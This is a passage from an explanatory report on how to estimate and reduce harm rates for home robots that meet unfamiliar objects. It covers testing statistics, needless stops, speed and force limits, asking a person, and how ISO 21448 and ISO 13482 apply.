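In a 2018 talk, Koopman recommends testing a car for 3 to 10 times the distance expected between critical mishaps. At one mishap per 100 million miles, the upper end is a billion miles, which he puts at about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The problem of needing so much testing predates self-driving cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin points to much earlier aerospace papers by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini.

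Koopman (2025) warns in a post to the same list (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. If the company in the example updated its robots weekly, each version would have only about 10,000 encounters, enough to show a harm rate below 3 in 10,000. The company could argue that most updates change little, but it would need evidence for that too.

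The rule of three also assumes that encounters are independent. A company can monitor unusual events and fix problems after near misses, but Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that it would still have to consider edge cases that occur together. Home robots with the same software will probably make the same mistake with the same new toy. If 2,000 families unwrap that toy on the same morning, the robots could cause several years' worth of expected harm in a day, even after a long, clean record.

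Developers could get a provisional figure sooner by measuring the factors separately. If a robot mishandled 10 of 1,000 unknown objects, the 95% interval for $m$ would be 0.5% to 1.8%. They could then stage 3,000 typical mistakes in a laboratory, with dummies in place of people. If none would have caused harm, $h$ is probably below 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two upper limits gives about 1 harm in 55,000 encounters. This takes 4,000 trials instead of more than 160,000. But people have to choose what the robot will drop or knock over, so the laboratory trials would include only mistakes that someone has thought of. Koopman makes the same criticism of closed tracks and simulators.

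### The cost of needless stops

If a home robot stopped at every unknown object, most owners would probably be pressing "continue" without looking long before the first useful stop, even though stopping seems the cautious choice until there is evidence that the robot handles such objects safely. If 1 unknown object in 1,000 is dangerous and the robot meets one new kind a week, its owner would see a needless stop nearly every week and a useful one about every 19 years.

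Even the useful stops would rarely prevent an injury, because the robot would have handled most dangerous objects correctly. With the earlier assumption of one harm per 100,000 encounters, the robots make 100,000 stops for each harm they prevent. If every stop takes a minute of someone's attention, preventing one harm costs about 1,700 hours. That might be a fair price for avoiding a serious burn, but it is absurd for a chipped mug. If $p$ is the chance that carrying on will do harm, $L$ is how bad that harm would be, and $c$ is the cost of a stop, then stopping is worthwhile when

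$$p \, L > c$$

The encounter rate determines how quickly these problems add up. If three in ten targets were unlisted, as in OK-Robot's first-pass trials, a robot that did ten errands a day and stopped at every unlisted target would stop about 1,100 times a year instead of 52.

The robot might do better by screening for danger instead of unfamiliarity. Suppose a detector looks for blades, flames, heat, medicine bottles and anything alive, and flags 90% of dangerous unknown objects and 5% of harmless ones. The robot would then make about 55 needless stops per useful one instead of 999. The detector would still miss a tenth of the dangerous objects, so the robot would need another safeguard against those.

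Car makers face the same trade-off with automatic emergency braking, because a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. The predecessor of a road-vehicle standard discussed below (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2019) has an annex on how to define and validate an acceptable false-alarm rate for these systems. Home robot designers could also set a limit on needless stops, preferably based on how many stops owners will tolerate before ignoring or disabling them.

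The assumption that 1 in 1,000 unknown objects is dangerous is hard to check. If it were true, a random sample of 171 unknown objects, the number of objects OK-Robot was sent to fetch on its first pass, would have an 84% chance of containing no dangerous ones. Koopman compares severe car crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million lottery tickets would probably see no jackpot and might conclude that jackpots don't exist.

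Stopping can also be dangerous. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade group, points out that robots that must balance may fall over when they lose power. A robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil is not safe either. In HomeLoop, switching off the stove was the wrong response when a resident was just cooking. Designers need to choose a safe way to end each task, such as lowering the pan onto the nearest clear surface.

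### Choosing where to intervene

Designers can reduce harm by helping the robot recognize more things, by limiting its movements whatever it recognizes, or by having it ask a person. They could choose between these on the basis of measurements that companies are able to make:

| Response | Factor it mainly lowers | Measurements that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Wider recognition | Chance of mishandling, $m$ | The same kinds keep recurring in the log, and correct labels prevent most of the mistakes |
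| Limits on force, speed and distance | Chance that a mistake does harm, $h$ | Most harm comes from contact, and the robot can still do its chores within the limits |
| Asking a person | Chance of mishandling, $m$ | The robot notices most unknown things, questions are few, and answers arrive in time and are usually right |

Training robots to recognize more things seems most useful for hazards that are both severe and fairly common. A designer can train and test a detector thoroughly on knives, medicines, hot pans, children and pets, even if it can never cover every household object. Adding the next thousand rare objects will probably improve safety less, because few are dangerous and each seldom appears.

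The failure data don't show how much recognition matters for safety. By the earlier estimate, missing labels explained only about 2% of OK-Robot's first-pass failures, but that study tested errands, and an object that rarely spoils an errand may still hurt someone. A company would need to know what share of harmful or nearly harmful mistakes correct labels would have prevented. Controlled comparisons like HomeRobot's could measure this if researchers scored collisions and dangerous placements as well as completed tasks.

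**Safety limits that don't depend on recognition** apply equally to objects nobody thought of. Koopman's 2018 talk describes a common way to build them, using two programs. The "doer" performs the task and can be a learned model that nobody fully trusts. The "checker" is conventional software with a simple definition of safe bounds, and it intervenes when the machine leaves those bounds. To keep the definition simple, engineers can exclude some safe behaviour. Safety depends entirely on the checker, so they have to build it to a higher standard than the doer.

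For a home robot, the checker might monitor speed, grip force and the distance to the nearest surface. Slowing down is especially effective in a collision because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed:

$$\text{energy} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{moving mass} \times \text{speed}^2$$

An arm with a moving mass of 4 kg has 2 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and half a joule at half that speed, whether it is about to hit a vase or a cat. The lower speed also gives the robot more time to stop, or someone more time to get out of the way.

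Strict limits make the robot less useful. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, studied driving rules that offer provable safety for things such as following distance. They found that allowing for worst-case conditions may greatly restrict what the car can do, and that in some situations safety cannot be guaranteed. In a home, a robot 45 cm wide that kept 20 cm clear on both sides would need an 85 cm gap, wider than many interior doorways. The robot also has to come closer than 20 cm to anything it picks up, so the distance limit has to be relaxed just when a mistake about the object matters most.

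These limits also do not prevent harm that involves no hard contact. A robot can slowly and gently put a grill lighter in a toy basket, leave pills within a toddler's reach, or open a door and let the cat out. Whether force and speed limits should come first therefore depends on what share of serious harm comes from impact and squeezing, which will differ between a vacuum cleaner and a tidying robot. For a tidying robot, designers could add rules about where things go, such as never putting an unidentified object where a child can reach it, but such a rule still requires the robot to detect that it has not identified the object.

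**Asking a person** depends on the same ability. Koopman lists four conditions for remote assistance to keep robotaxis safe, and each has a counterpart in a home:

- *The machine has to know when to ask.* Koopman considers this far from solved, because learned models tend to be overconfident about unusual cases. On the benchmark mentioned earlier, the best model identified 43% of the questions it could not answer. If a home robot noticed the same share of its unknown encounters, asking could prevent at most 43% of the harm, lowering the assumed 5 harms a year to about 3.
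- *The person has to understand what is going on.* Residents have an advantage here because they usually know what the thing on the floor is. A remote worker may see only a blurred knitted object, and may not have seen what happened just before the robot asked.
- *The person needs enough time and control to help.* Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene may take a remote assistant tens of seconds or longer. That is fine if the question is about a stationary vase but useless if a crawling baby is approaching the robot.
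- *People make mistakes that the machine may be unable to catch.* A resident may tell the robot to carry on without looking, especially after hundreds of needless questions.

The workload would be manageable on most days. If every one of the 520,000 encounters led to a two-minute call, remote staff would spend about 47 hours a day on calls, the work of roughly six people on eight-hour shifts. But Koopman warns that a power cut could make many robotaxis call for remote help at once. Home robots might do the same on Christmas morning, and they would then need a safe way to wait for help.

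Most of the measurements needed for this choice are missing. That probably favours starting with the physical limits, because designers can test those without knowing what the robot will meet. Asking makes the most sense when a mistake would be hard to undo and nothing is lost by waiting, such as before the robot throws away an unfamiliar bottle.

Designers should estimate harm rates separately for different kinds of harm and different groups of people, because a fall in the total number of harms would not show that a design is good enough. A robot that broke fewer dishes than its owners but occasionally injured a toddler might still lower the total. In work on self-driving cars, Koopman and Widen reject a single net-risk figure as the test of acceptable safety. One of their other criteria is that the technology should not shift risk onto vulnerable people.

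### What the safety standards cover

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), addresses almost exactly this problem for cars. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because the software misperceives its surroundings or the specification is incomplete. One of its examples is an uncommon road sign that the car can't process properly because it is missing from the specification. A home robot is in the same position when it meets an object that its safety rules don't cover.

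Under ISO 21448, developers evaluate known scenarios and, separately, the remaining risk from unknown hazardous ones. They set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and a validation target to show that they have met it. The target could be an endurance run of a chosen length without hazardous behaviour, and the rule of three gives the minimum length. *Automotive Industry Insights*, published by the automotive standards association ASAM, describes the goal as showing that the system is safe in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting further unknown, unsafe ones is sufficiently low. The acceptance criterion determines what is low enough.

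The standard's headings for reducing risk include "system modification", "functional restrictions" and "handing over authority", which correspond roughly to better recognition, physical limits and asking a person. The 2022 edition also added a clause on what manufacturers should monitor and resolve once customers are using the vehicle. Makers of home robots could borrow all this, but the standard does not require them to, because it covers series-production road vehicles.

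ISO 13482 is the standard most relevant to home robots. The edition in force in mid-2026 was *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which ISO last reviewed and confirmed in 2020. It covers mobile servant robots, among other types, and sets requirements for safe design, protective measures and information for users. It came out long before robots such as NEO or Figure's humanoids.

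A second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was then a final draft awaiting approval. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar notice from a testing company, already refers to an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026", so publication was probably close. The 2024 consultation draft has clauses on collisions, speed control, force control, object sensing, limits to the space where a robot may operate, and autonomous decisions and actions. Developers decide how reliable a safety function must be by estimating the severity of a hazard, its probability and the possibility of avoiding it, which is close to the chain at the start of this section.

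No clause heading in that draft corresponds to ISO 21448's evaluation of unknown scenarios. The clause on autonomous decisions could cover a robot that misidentifies an object, and the force and speed clauses would apply whatever the object was. But the draft's annex lists significant hazards, and developers who work only from such a list can miss what is not on it, as a robot with a fixed set of labels can. A manufacturer could fill the gap by applying the ISO 21448 process alongside ISO 13482, with an acceptance criterion per unknown encounter or per hour in a home.

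Two other standards are less relevant than they may sound. EN IEC 62849:2026 includes stronger obstacle-avoidance tests for household robots, but iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026) describes these as performance tests, not safety requirements. ISO is developing a standard for industrial robots that fall over when they lose power, including humanoids. Franklin expects that standard around May 2028.
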